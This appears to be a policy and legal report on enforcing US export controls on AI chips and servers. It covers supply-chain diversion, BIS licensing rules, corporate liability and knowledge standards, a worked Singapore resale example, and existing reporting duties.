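# Enforcing export controls on AI chips and servers through reporting duties and corporate liability

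## How AI chips and servers are sold, and who polices their export

Export controls on AI chips are US rules about who may receive the processors that train and run large AI models. The United States introduced the first in October 2022 to limit what China's armed forces and Chinese AI developers could obtain, and has revised the rules every year since. They cover AI chips, meaning processors fast enough at AI calculations to need a US export licence for some destinations or buyers, and AI servers, the computers that manufacturers build around several such chips, typically four to eight. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, issues the licences.

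Export controls are harder to enforce after the first sale, because hardware that leaves its first seller lawfully can still end up in a country, with a buyer or in a use that BIS never authorised. Officials call this diversion. BIS is a small agency, so it relies on companies in the trade to do much of the work of preventing it. The government can make them report where the hardware goes, punish them when it goes to the wrong place, and push them to run compliance programmes, which are in-house systems for screening customers, checking deliveries and stopping doubtful sales. These measures all depend on what a seller can know, which varies a great deal along the supply chain.

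### From the designer to the data centre

Nvidia, the American company whose chips are at the centre of most of these disputes, designs its processors, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how the chips reach customers. Some customers buy directly from Nvidia, and others buy from companies that build servers, such as Super Micro, Dell, Lenovo, Gigabyte and HPE. Others buy through a longer chain of distributors and resellers. The large distributors, including Arrow Electronics, Ingram Micro and TD Synnex, are few and rarely sell to the final customer. The many resellers they supply are mostly small and scattered around the world.

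On the longest of these routes, Nvidia sells the chip to a server maker. Nvidia knows the chip's serial number, the name of the company that paid and the address of the factory that took delivery, but it does not automatically learn who will get the finished server.

The server maker mounts the chip in a server that has its own serial number, and can record which chip went into which server. If it then sells the server to a distributor, it sees only the distributor's payment and warehouse. A mismatch between chips bought and servers sold can also be innocent, because holding stock is normal in this business. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2026) describes firms such as Lenovo and Super Micro as typically stockpiling chips well above current sales to hedge against shortages and rising costs. The same stock may have supplied Chinese companies that wanted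 to buy ahead of new restrictions.

The distributor knows which reseller ordered the server, and perhaps the project that the reseller named. Only the reseller deals with the end user, the company that says it will run the server, so it is usually the reseller who hears what the server is for and arranges the last delivery. This is awkward for the US government because the seller that knows the customer best is often a small foreign firm, while the large American companies that officials can most easily reach are two or three sales away from the customer.

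A carrier's tracking data and a warehouse receipt can show that a crate arrived at a data centre, and an inventory list can show that someone recorded the right serial numbers, but none of these records shows that the server was ever switched on. The seller may find out by accident, through a support call or a warranty claim. In a 2026 case against three men with ties to Super Micro, US prosecutors allege that non-working replicas with copied serial-number stickers stood in for servers already on their way to China. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want inspectors to test whether the equipment runs, as well as read the labels.

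In direct sales to the largest cloud companies, the paying customer, the owner and the operator are usually the same well-known firm, and the delivery address is its own data centre, so physical diversion is much less of a worry. But cloud companies rent out computing power, and the chip seller knows little about who rents it. In September 2026 the Chinese company Tencent reportedly signed a five-year lease for several Oracle data centres in Southeast Asia, to train its models on Nvidia chips that it could not have bought for use in China. Tencent could have used the chips without moving them from where Oracle installed them. The Congressional Research Service says Oracle dropped the deal in November under pressure from the Trump administration.

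Smaller cloud providers present both problems. Megaspeed, a Singapore company and Nvidia cloud partner, reportedly provided $7.5 billion worth of Nvidia Blackwell chips to Southeast Asian data centres that Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent used. An Nvidia spokesperson said in November 2026 that the company had put Megaspeed on an internal block list in June 2025 and barred direct sales and shipments to it. But trade and shipping data reportedly showed Nvidia hardware still reaching entities linked to Megaspeed after that date. Both accounts can be true, because a chip designer that stops its own sales to a customer does not stop others who hold its products from selling to that customer.

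### What the rules cover

The controls are in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules on exports of civilian goods that also have military uses. The EAR give each type of controlled item a number. AI chips fall under 3A090 and the computers that contain them under 4A090. Some servers and other products are mainly classified under other numbers, for instance because they also encrypt data. To cover these, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) added paragraphs ending in ".z" to nine item numbers, so a company cannot avoid the controls on a chip by putting it inside another product.

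Whether a chip is fast enough to fall under 3A090 depends largely on its total processing performance, or TPP. This is the number of operations it performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length

A chip that performs 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 16,000. Multiplying by bit length allows a fair comparison between chips, since most processors run faster on shorter numbers. BIS moved towards this measure after Nvidia responded to the 2022 rule with two chips for China, the A800 and H800, in which it cut the speed of the link between chips from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. The 2023 rule covered both chips by using TPP and performance density, which relates TPP to the area of the chip.

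US law also reaches chips that never enter the United States. Under the EAR's foreign direct product rule, a chip that a foreign factory makes with certain US technology, software or equipment can be subject to the EAR as if it came from the United States. The obligation then stays with the chip, which US agencies describe in guidance to foreign companies as "the law follows the goods". Sending the chip from one foreign country to another is a reexport, and transferring it to a new holder within the same country is an in-country transfer. Either can require a licence, even when buyer and seller are both foreign.

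Whether a sale needs a licence depends on where the hardware is going and who is getting it. The EAR sort countries into groups, and the most important here is Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. It includes China, and with it Hong Kong. The chip rules treat Macau the same way. BIS also keeps an Entity List of companies and other parties that it considers a risk to US security or foreign policy, and exporters need a licence to send them many kinds of goods.

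Ownership can also trigger a licence requirement. The law firm Crowell & Moring explains in *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) that a requirement BIS established on 17 November 2023 covers any company that is headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, or whose ultimate parent is, wherever the company operates. A Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company therefore needs the same licence as its parent. BIS restated the requirement on 31 May 2026 because its decision not to enforce a later rule had left exporters unsure whether the older one still applied.

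The test applies only to the recipient of an export, so it does not cover sales inside the United States. Inspur, a Chinese state-owned server maker, went on the Entity List in 2023. According to the Congressional Research Service, it reportedly then set up a US subsidiary, Aivres, with a plant in California, and Aivres shipped advanced chips to Chinese users in Southeast Asia. PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell AI chips made their way to China* describes one such route, through an Indonesian telecoms provider, which lawyers thought lawful under the rules at the time. In September 2025 BIS issued a rule to extend the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed firms. It has since suspended that rule until 10 January 2027 as part of a trade agreement with China.

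When an export requires a licence, BIS can refuse the application, grant it or grant it with conditions. For years it refused nearly all applications to send advanced chips to China. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200 and chips of similar power. By May, BIS had reportedly approved H200 sales to ten Chinese firms and to distributors including Lenovo and Foxconn.

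In October 2022 BIS imposed the first controls on advanced chips and the computers that contain them. In October 2023 it rewrote the thresholds and added the headquarters test, changes that took effect that November. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for most of the world. In May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. Case-by-case review for China followed in January 2026. On 19 November 2026 BIS formally withdrew the Diffusion Rule and, in the same document, put new controls on data centres that serve Chinese companies remotely and on exports to five countries with a high risk of diversion.

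That last document, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), uses the term "Super Intelligence (SI)", which earlier rules do not. Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that President Trump ordered agencies in September 2026 to replace "AI" with "SI" or "superintelligence", but that some still use "AI". An "SI chip" in a US rule means the same thing as an AI chip.

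### Who does what

BIS writes the rules, decides on licences and investigates violations. The Departments of Defense, State and Energy also take part in licensing decisions, though BIS chairs the committee that handles their disagreements. BIS said in a press release that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the November 2026 rule. BIS can fine a company without going to court, add a foreign firm to the Entity List and send officials to check whether exported goods are at the location listed in the paperwork. It can also notify a company, through an "is informed" letter, that a particular kind of sale needs a licence. Some former officials think BIS should have sent Nvidia such a letter about Megaspeed.

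The Justice Department prosecutes criminal cases, for which it must obtain an indictment and, if the accused is abroad, extradition. Customs and Border Protection monitors the ports. Before goods leave the United States, the exporter or its freight forwarder files an electronic declaration of the shipment's contents and destination. These filings are not public, but Customs, BIS and the Census Bureau can consult them.

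US export declarations miss much of the trade. A server shipped from a factory in Taiwan to a data centre in Malaysia crosses no US border, so it ordinarily generates no US declaration. Avellar and Grunewald point out that declarations, where they exist, show a company's cumulative shipments rather than what a data centre holds today. The general record-keeping rules do not require anyone to keep an inventory, except in a small programme for data centres that BIS has approved in advance, whose operators must log their hardware and report twice a year. To follow a chip further, investigators may need a foreign company's books or access to its building, which generally requires a foreign government's help.

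Licensing would fill part of the gap, because an applicant has to name the buyer and the use before anything ships. But from May 2025 until November 2026, a company could send AI chips to most of Southeast Asia without a licence if the recipient had no Chinese parent and the seller had no reason to suspect a forbidden use. The Congressional Research Service describes the May 2025 change as a move from licensing in advance to a "more reactive enforcement posture". The administration had reasons for this choice. BIS said that the Diffusion Rule stifled innovation and burdened companies, and several foreign governments resented their place in its ranking of countries. But a former assistant secretary of commerce who worked on export controls under President Biden told the Wall Street Journal that the government "is pushing it on the companies to do their own due diligence".

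There is a sensible case for relying on sellers to police exports. They deal with the customer before the goods move and can refuse an order in an afternoon, whereas an indictment comes years later, if at all. But sellers also earn money on every order they accept, and most cannot trace the goods past the next warehouse. How hard the law requires them to look beyond that point depends, for BIS, on what they knew or had reason to know.

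## What the law makes a company answer for

Liability under the EAR can be strict, so BIS can fine a company for shipping an AI server to China without a required licence even if nobody at the company realised it needed one. But the company that ships the server to China is often neither its maker nor its first seller. The maker and earlier sellers are usually liable for the diversion only if their staff knew about it or had strong reason to expect it.

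### Violations without fault

The basic provision is the U.S. Code's *§ 4819. Penalties*, which comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Anyone who does what the EAR forbid, or fails to do what they require, violates it. BIS's *Enforcement and Protective Measures*, the matching part of the EAR, lists nearly the same violations. Some depend on the company's state of mind. For example, evasion requires an intent to evade, and selling, moving, financing or servicing goods is a violation if the company does it "with knowledge" that someone has broken the rules on those goods or is about to. Exporting without a required licence is a violation regardless of what the company knew or intended.

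The leading case is *Iran Air v. Kugelman* (1993), decided by the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In 1985 Iran Air ordered three signal generators, which engineers use to test aircraft communications equipment, from Fluke Germany. The generators came from Fluke's American factory through a Dutch affiliate. Invoices within the Fluke group carried a warning that the US licence covered only West Germany, but the invoice to Iran Air did not. The airline took delivery in Frankfurt and shipped the generators to Iran without the reexport licence that US rules required. The Commerce Department fined Iran Air $100,000, then the maximum, without alleging that the airline knew it was breaking the law.

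The court agreed that Iran Air was liable. Commerce had deleted the word "knowingly" from the regulation in 1980, and the court thought the statute allowed this. But the court sent the penalty back because the official who imposed the maximum had not explained why an inadvertent mistake deserved it.

The reasoning in *Iran Air* is now weaker in one respect, because the judges relied on *Chevron*, which the Supreme Court overruled in 2024. Under *Chevron*, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Strict liability still has other support. When Congress passed the 2018 Act, it kept the existing regulations in force, and it wrote "willfully" into the criminal provision but not the civil one.

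The same court, the D.C. Circuit, relied on those points in *Federal Express Corporation v. United States Department of Commerce* (2022). BIS had accused FedEx of 53 violations for carrying aircraft parts and equipment to a French company and a Pakistani nuclear research institute, both on the Entity List. FedEx's screening software flagged a recipient only if its name exactly matched the full name on the list, even when the address was identical or nearly so. FedEx settled for $500,000 and then sued, arguing unsuccessfully that a carrier could not "aid" a violation it did not know about.

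The 2018 Act excludes the ordinary kind of lawsuit against an agency's decision, so FedEx had to meet an unusually high standard and show that Commerce had plainly exceeded its powers. Amazon did not have to meet that standard in *Amazon Services LLC v. United States Department of Agriculture* (2024), which it won in the D.C. Circuit. The Agriculture Department had fined it $1 million because foreign sellers sent banned foods to its warehouses. The court held that aiding someone else's violation normally requires "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation", and that providing a neutral service is not enough. It did not overrule the 2022 FedEx decision, which it distinguished partly because export control concerns national security. But a company that helps with someone else's export now has a better argument than it had in 2022. The ruling hardly helps a company that itself exports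 without a licence, which still has almost no argument.

In civil cases, BIS considers fault mainly when deciding how to respond to a violation. Its penalty guidelines treat wilfulness, recklessness and repeated conduct as reasons for a heavier penalty. If the violation was an isolated, good-faith mistake, BIS may send a warning letter or take no action.

A criminal violation of export controls requires wilfulness, which courts generally take to mean that the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful. Prosecutors need not show that the defendant had read the particular regulation.

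### The maximum penalties

The 2018 Act set the maximum civil fine at $300,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The fixed amount rises with inflation and was $374,474 in January 2025, according to BIS's *Penalties*. The fixed amount hardly matters for AI servers. If a company sells 100 servers at an assumed price of $300,000 each, the transaction is worth $30 million and the maximum civil fine is $60 million.

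The criminal fine under the Act is at most $1 million per violation, so for a company it can be far smaller than the civil fine. But after a conviction the government can also take the gross proceeds of the sale, and individuals face up to 20 years in prison.

BIS can also deny a company its export privileges. A denial order can bar the company from exporting anything subject to the EAR and bar others from exporting those items to it. For a server maker that buys its processors from Nvidia, a denial order could be worse than the fine. After a criminal conviction, BIS can keep the ban in place for up to ten years and extend it to related companies.

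### What counts as knowledge

The regulation in the *Iran Air* case barred anyone from reexporting the goods from Germany without permission, regardless of what they knew, but a company that exported the goods from the United States broke the rule only if it knew that someone would reexport them. Iran Air moved the generators to Iran and was strictly liable. As far as the government's lawyer knew, the Commerce Department never brought a case against any of the Fluke companies that had supplied them.

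Under the present rules, a seller that lawfully supplies an independent buyer is generally not responsible for what the buyer does next, unless the seller had knowledge of it. Knowledge is also a condition of many controls on end users and end uses, including the one BIS used in 2023 to stop AI chips from reaching foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies.

"Knowledge" has a broader meaning in the EAR than in ordinary speech. It includes "an awareness of a high probability" that something is true or will happen. Investigators can infer that awareness if a person consciously disregarded known facts or deliberately avoided learning them. Carelessness alone does not meet the definition, because the definition requires awareness. In 2004 BIS proposed in the Federal Register to replace "high probability" with "more likely than not" and to add a "reasonable person" standard, which would have made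 knowledge easier to prove. The current definition still uses "high probability".

Sanctions law has a similar rule for sales through distributors. The Treasury penalised Epsilon Electronics, an American company, for exporting goods to a foreign distributor with reason to know that they were intended for Iran. Crowell & Moring's *D.C. Circuit Finds Part of OFAC Penalty Arbitrary & Capricious* (2017) reports that the court upheld this standard and did not require the Treasury to show that the goods arrived in Iran, though it found fault with part of the penalty. *Epsilon Electronics*, by the law firm Steptoe, concludes from the case that an exporter has a defence if it could not reasonably have known about the resale.

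### Red flags and self-blinding

BIS explains how companies should handle doubtful sales in its "Know Your Customer" guidance, a supplement to the EAR. If nothing looks suspicious, a seller can generally rely on what the customer tells it and, according to BIS, has "no affirmative duty" to inquire or verify. If the seller receives information that suggests diversion, which BIS calls a red flag, it must ask about the end use, end user and final destination, and reconsider the sale based on the answers. If it still has doubts, it must either refuse the sale or submit the facts to BIS, for example in a licence application, and wait for a reply.

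The guidance lists 29 red flags, although BIS has suspended the last. Some are old and general, such as a customer who declines installation that buyers normally want, has little business background, or gives a freight company's address as the final destination. Another, which is much harder on the AI server trade, applies when a seller receives an order and is uncertain who will finally own or use the goods. BIS mentions advanced computing items as a case where a seller would typically know. A server maker that sells to a distributor's warehouse without learning who the end user is may therefore already have a red flag, even if the distributor is respectable. This is hard to reconcile with a trade in which distributors routinely buy for stock.

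A company also cannot escape liability by deliberately avoiding bad news, and a policy of doing so would usually make the penalty heavier. BIS calls this self-blinding and gives the example of sales staff who tell customers not to discuss where the goods are going. An employee's knowledge can count as the company's, so BIS expects companies to have a procedure for passing suspicions to a senior person. It says that failing to set one up could itself be a form of self-blinding.

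BIS applied these ideas in its case against Cadence, an American maker of chip-design software. Cadence sold to a Chinese customer, CSCC, which BIS said was an alias for the National University of Defense Technology, a military university on the Entity List. In July 2025 Cadence pleaded guilty to a criminal charge and settled with BIS, at a combined cost of $140 million. *From Peanuts to Elephant-Sized Penalties* (Carlson, 2025) lists the facts BIS used. CSCC's address closely matched one on the university's campus. Some of Cadence's local employees wrote the university's Chinese name beside CSCC's initials, and technical staff installed hardware at the university. Finance staff found no website or credit history for CSCC.

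BIS combined what Cadence's sales, technical, finance and legal staff each knew, and did not allege that the company's only export control officer knew any of it. Cadence had asked CSCC for a letter confirming that no forbidden user was involved, but BIS did not think this resolved the warning signs. Carlson, who runs a compliance consultancy, sees the case as the start of an era of "high probability" enforcement. Carlson may be right about how BIS will behave, but Cadence settled, so no court decided whether BIS had read the definition correctly. Carlson also acknowledges that courts may combine what different employees know to find that a company knew the facts, but not to find that it intended to break the law.

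In May 2025, when BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, it also published guidance on preventing diversion of AI chips and products that contain them. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*, the guidance added red flags about customers and their transactions and recommended specific checks. The red flags have more legal force in practice than the recommended checks, because a seller that has read the list will find it hard to argue that it did not recognize a warning sign. BIS also warned that it could put a foreign company on the Entity List for certain activities, such as training AI models for Chinese parties that could support weapons of mass destruction, even if the company had broken no export rule.

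These duties apply to foreign resellers too. The law firm MassPoint PLLC quotes BIS as telling banks that its ban on knowingly assisting violations binds people "regardless of location", headquarters or nationality. Iran Air, for example, was a foreign company that moved goods between two foreign countries. Collecting a fine from a small reseller in Asia can be harder, and BIS may achieve more with a denial order or an Entity List entry, which discourages other companies from supplying the reseller.

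### A sale through Singapore

Suppose that in August 2026 an American server maker sells 100 AI servers to a distributor in Singapore. The distributor sells them to a local reseller, which ships them to China without a licence. None of the three companies has a Chinese parent. At that time, Singapore as a destination did not trigger a licence requirement for the first two sales, so only the shipment to China was unlawful in itself. Whether the server maker and the distributor are liable depends on what they learned before they sold the servers.

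In the first version, the distributor is well established, names the reseller, and identifies a Singapore data centre as the end user. The order suits the data centre, and nothing looks wrong.

In the second, the reseller declines installation. The distributor asks why, visits the data centre and finds engineers there, along with enough power and space for the servers. It tells the server maker what it has learned. The reseller's explanation is credible but later turns out to be a deception.

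In the third example, the reseller has almost no business history, declines installation and wants the servers sent to a freight company. Both sellers know this. They ask for a signed statement that the servers will stay in Singapore, receive it, and go ahead with the sale.

In the fourth, the reseller sends both sellers an email that names a customer in Shenzhen. A sales manager at each company replies that nobody should put such things in writing, and approves the sale.

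| Facts | Server maker | Distributor | Reseller |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning signs | Civil liability unlikely; no crime | Civil liability unlikely; no crime | Civil liability; a crime if wilful |
| Warning sign, credible answer | Civil liability unlikely; no crime | Civil liability unlikely; no crime | Civil liability; a crime if wilful |
| Several warning signs, only a signed promise | Civil liability likely; a crime only with proof of wilfulness | Civil liability likely; a crime only with proof of wilfulness | Civil liability; a crime if wilful |
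| Clear warning ignored | Civil liability; serious criminal exposure | Civil liability; serious criminal exposure | Civil liability; a crime if wilful |

Like Iran Air, the reseller made the unlicensed shipment, so it is strictly liable in all four versions, even if it had never heard of the EAR. Prosecutors would have to prove more, but a reseller that invented a Singapore end user to hide the real one would struggle to claim it thought the sale was lawful.

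The table rates the server maker's civil liability in the first version as "unlikely" rather than ruling it out because the FedEx decision leaves some doubt. BIS could in theory charge an innocent seller with causing or aiding the reseller's violation, since it regards that as a strict liability offence too. But FedEx carried the unlawful shipments, whereas the server maker completed a lawful sale before the unlawful shipment began. A charge would also be hard to reconcile with BIS's advice that a seller may rely on its customer when there are no red flags. The carrier that took the servers to China would face a greater risk of liability.

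In the third version, the two sellers did ask, but they asked the party they had reason to doubt and accepted its word. Cadence's letter from CSCC was the same kind of assurance. A court might still decide that the warning signs did not amount to a high probability of diversion, hence the "likely" in the table. In the fourth version, knowledge would be hard to dispute. The managers' replies would also help prosecutors, because people who want a destination kept out of the record usually know something is wrong with it. The managers themselves could go to prison.

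If only the distributor had received the email, the server maker would be in the same position as in the first version. A company answers for what its own employees know, and BIS would need some further fact to attribute an independent distributor's knowledge to the server maker.

The server maker can also become liable after the sale. If an engineer in China calls for technical support and gives the serial number of one of the 100 servers, the maker has a reason to ask how the server got there. Once the maker knows the export was unlawful, it would itself violate the law by repairing or upgrading the server.

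A new licence requirement would apply to the same sale in December 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), companies have needed a licence since 19 November to send AI chips and servers to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. The requirement does not apply to qualifying end users and recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States, provided that the seller reports the transaction. None of the parties in the example would qualify, so the server maker would need a licence to export the servers, and the distributor would need authorisation to pass them to the reseller. Without these approvals, each would be strictly liable even in the version with no warning signs.

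A seller that obtained a licence and kept to its conditions would answer for the reseller's later shipment to China on much the same basis as before. The new requirement makes it much riskier to sell without asking who the buyer is, but it does not make a licensed seller liable for everything that happens to the goods afterwards. If a buyer falsely claims to have an American parent, then on a strict reading the seller has exported without a licence it needed, although BIS might well decide that a careful seller deserved no penalty.

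### Subsidiaries of Chinese companies

If the Singapore distributor had been a subsidiary of a Chinese company, the server maker would have needed a licence in August as well. BIS's guidance of 31 May 2026 confirmed the headquarters requirement and started an argument about whether Chinese companies had been free to buy AI chips through foreign subsidiaries for the previous year.

According to BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), the headquarters requirement began in 2023 as a control on end users. In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule moved it, for the most powerful class of chips, to another section of the EAR as part of a worldwide licence requirement. BIS argues that when it declined to enforce the Diffusion Rule in May 2025, it gave up only that rule's new requirements, which did not include the headquarters requirement.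 Tolomia (2026) reports in Quartz that a BIS spokesperson likewise told reporters the guidance clarified requirements "in place since 2023".

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, blamed the need for the guidance on BIS's decision not to enforce some of its own controls, according to Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China to buy*. The article also reports a claim that Chinese companies acquired hundreds of thousands of advanced chips through subsidiaries outside China. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* says that chips may have gone to Chinese subsidiaries in places such as Malaysia for almost a year, but that nobody knows how many. Crowell & Moring describes the guidance as closing an "ambiguity" and confirms that the 2023 requirement remained in force.

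BIS has the stronger textual argument, since it never repealed the requirement and disclaimed only what the Diffusion Rule added. But the critics are right that BIS created the confusion. It moved an old requirement into a new rule, announced that it would not enforce the new rule, and then waited a year to explain what had happened to the old requirement. If exporters took the announcement at face value in the meantime, there was a gap in practice even if the requirement still applied in law.

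BIS told genuine data centre operators that they could keep using and servicing their chips "until further notice", seemingly to avoid a disruption. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* reads this as covering data centres that may have received chips without the necessary licence. The guidance makes no similar promise to the companies that sold the chips. BIS evidently thinks that some past sales may have been unlawful, because the guidance refers readers to the procedure for voluntary self-disclosure, in which a company reports its own violation in return for a lower penalty.

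The move to another section may also have changed what a seller must know. The 2023 version depended on the seller's knowledge. BIS's guidance says only that a licence is required when the chips are "for" a company with a Chinese headquarters or ultimate parent. If a court read that literally, a seller that failed to discover a Chinese parent could be strictly liable, even if there were no red flags.

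### Companies half-owned by listed firms

The rule that would extend the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed firms is still suspended. The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, but BIS extended it through 10 January 2027 (BIS, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2026). The rule will take effect again after that date unless BIS extends the suspension again.

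The rule would put a heavier burden on sellers than the ordinary red flags do. Under the suspended item on BIS's list of red flags, a seller who knows that a foreign customer has an owner on the Entity List would have to find out how large the owner's share is. If the seller could not, it would have to get a licence where sales to the owner would need one, unless an exception applied. While the item is suspended, a listed firm's subsidiary does not face the same restrictions merely because of who owns it.

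For AI chips, the headquarters requirement already covers many of the companies that the half-ownership rule would cover. The half-ownership rule would matter more for joint ventures, which may have no Chinese ultimate parent, and for companies owned by listed firms from countries outside the arms-embargo group. It would also apply to many goods besides AI chips.

### The objection about fair notice

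Companies complain that the law leaves them unsure what is illegal. They argue that the Constitution bars the government from punishing someone who had no fair notice that the conduct was illegal. Exporters often cite *Exxon Mobil v. Mnuchin*, a sanctions case that a federal court in Texas decided in 2019.

In 2014 Exxon signed agreements with the Russian oil company Rosneft. Rosneft's president, Igor Sechin, signed for the company. The United States had sanctioned Sechin but not Rosneft. The Treasury fined Exxon $2 million for receiving services from a sanctioned person. Exxon replied that US officials had publicly described the sanctions as aimed at Sechin's personal assets. The Treasury answered that its regulations banned receiving his services, with no exception for company business, and that its guidance on the Burma sanctions had already warned about such signatures. A court cancelled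 the fine because it thought neither the regulations nor the Burma guidance had given Exxon fair notice.

The government has had more success against fair notice and due process claims in other cases. Iran Air also claimed that it lacked fair notice, but the court said the statute and regulations were clear enough that Commerce could impose civil penalties without proof of knowledge. Epsilon's due process argument failed as well. FedEx argued that strict liability for carriers violated due process, lost in the district court, and did not appeal on that point. BIS can also point out that it has published its definition of knowledge and a long list of red flags, and that a company in doubt can call its enforcement office or apply for a licence.

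That is a good answer to a company that complains about red flags in general, but a weaker one where officials have made confusing statements about the particular rule, as in Exxon's case. In the chip trade, the strongest case for this defence would be a company that sold AI servers to a Chinese firm's Malaysian subsidiary between May 2025 and May 2026. It could say that BIS had publicly disowned the rule that contained the licence requirement. BIS would reply that it had disowned only the new parts, and that a seller of such sensitive equipment should have asked. A court could reasonably side with the company, but the same argument would almost certainly fail for a sale after 31 May 2026.

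## What companies must report to the government

US rules impose several narrow reporting duties on different companies, mostly around the time of a sale. No rule requires companies to tell BIS where every exported AI chip is now. Exporters declare their shipments, chip factories report on some of their customers, and approved data centres list their hardware. A company that wants to sell H200-class chips to China must give BIS certifications and arrange for a US laboratory to test the chips. Since 19 November 2026, sellers have also had to report sales to American companies in five countries to make those sales without a licence.

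### Export declarations and company records

The broadest duty is to file an electronic export declaration. It lists the shipment's contents, quantity, value, destination and recipient, and the licence number if there is one. The Census Bureau's *Current FTR*, the regulations on these filings, requires the air waybill or bill of lading to carry a note that proves the declaration was filed or explains why the shipment did not need one.

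In *Who Is the Ultimate Consignee?* (2023), the Census Bureau tells exporters to name the recipient on the export declaration based on what they know at the time of export, even if the BIS licence names someone else. The Bureau accepts the difference because its rules do not require different agencies' documents to match. Officials who compare declarations with licences should therefore expect some innocent mismatches. The ordinary declaration also has no field for a server's serial number, so it does little to help identify a server that is later found in China.

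Suppose an exporter accurately declares 100 servers for a data centre in Singapore, and a reseller there sends them on to China three weeks later. If the exporter never finds out, the declaration stays on file unchanged.

The EAR also require companies to keep their export records, such as contracts, invoices and correspondence, for five years and to produce them when BIS asks. These records help investigators who already suspect someone, but they do not alert BIS to a problem, because BIS has to know which company to ask.

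BIS requires more detail for some other goods. *Special Reporting and Notification*, the part of the EAR on reports, sets an older duty for exports of certain high-performance computers to a group of countries called Computer Tier 3. By the end of the month after the export, the exporter must give BIS the end user's name, address and contact person, the carrier, the waybill number, and the model and serial number of each computer. The same part requires half-yearly reports, with serial numbers, on large unlicensed shipments of some thermal imaging cameras to a group of mostly friendly countries. A duty to report AI servers by serial number would therefore have precedent.

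### Quarterly reports by chip factories

A Chinese company that cannot buy Nvidia's chips may design its own and try to have a foreign factory make them, perhaps by ordering through another company. In 2024 a chip that TSMC had made for another customer turned up in an AI processor from Huawei, a Chinese technology company on the Entity List. BIS responded in January 2025 with *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). The rule requires factories to presume that many advanced chips are AI chips meant for data centres unless they have specific grounds to think otherwise. One such ground is that the designer has "authorized" or "approved" status.

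The factory must then report to BIS every quarter on its authorized designers. Each report names the designer and a contact person and includes a completed customer-vetting form. It also lists the AI chips the factory sold to the designer in that quarter, with product names, model numbers if known, and quantities. The quarters begin in February, May, August and November, and each report is due within 30 days of the quarter's end. BIS may therefore not learn until the end of November about chips the factory sold on 1 August.

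The factory can leave out of its report any designers that are both authorized and on BIS's list of approved companies. Nvidia was on the first version of that list, so the report is of little use for tracking Nvidia's chips, which are involved in most of the disputes described so far. It is mainly a check on smaller and less familiar designers. It also covers only the sale to the designer, not the designer's sales to its own customers.

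A BIS rule of April 2026 extended designers' deadline for seeking approval to 31 December 2026. Those that apply in time may keep authorized status for 180 days. After that, a factory that wants to keep making advanced chips for an unapproved designer will need another way to overcome the presumption. The November 2026 rule narrowed these alternatives for designers in some locations.

### Approved data centres

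BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* opened an existing programme to foreign data centres. Once BIS has vetted a site, sellers can ship controlled chips to it without applying for a licence each time. In return, the operator must keep an inventory and report to BIS twice a year.

Of the existing duties, this one comes closest to tracking where the hardware is after delivery. But the operator writes the report, and only every six months. Servers could leave the building months before the next report, and a dishonest operator could keep listing them after that. The serial-number stickers in the Super Micro case show why someone needs to inspect the machines even when the list looks accurate. The programme also covers only operators that chose to apply, and a company planning to divert chips has little reason to volunteer for BIS oversight.

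### The conditions on H200 sales to China

BIS collects much more information before sales of H200-class chips. When it opened these sales to case-by-case review in January 2026, it set conditions that applicants must meet to be likely to get a licence. Under the rule published in the Federal Register, a company's shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of its shipments to customers for use in the United States. For example, if Nvidia had shipped 400,000 H200s to customers for US use, it could ship at most 200,000 to China and Macau.

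The applicant must also confirm that the chips will not go to forbidden military users or uses. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* lists further evidence the applicant must supply, including a description of how the recipient will screen its own customers so that forbidden users cannot reach the chips remotely. The evidence also includes a list of intended cloud customers that are located in, or have a headquarters or ultimate parent in, Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela.

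Before export, an independent laboratory in the United States must confirm that the chips have the capabilities described in the application. The law firm Pillsbury explains that a company headquartered in an arms-embargoed country or Macau may not control the laboratory, and that the laboratory may choose a sample from each batch to test. The test can catch a seller that ships a faster chip than its licence allows, but it does not show where the chip goes next. Testing in the United States also helps because chips made in Taiwan must pass through the country on their way to China, which generates a US export declaration.

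The customer list and screening plan describe the recipient's intentions when the seller applies. A Chinese data centre can take on new customers the following month, and a military institute can rent computing power through a company with an innocuous name. Only the recipient sees the customer accounts, and BIS has limited ability to check them inside China.

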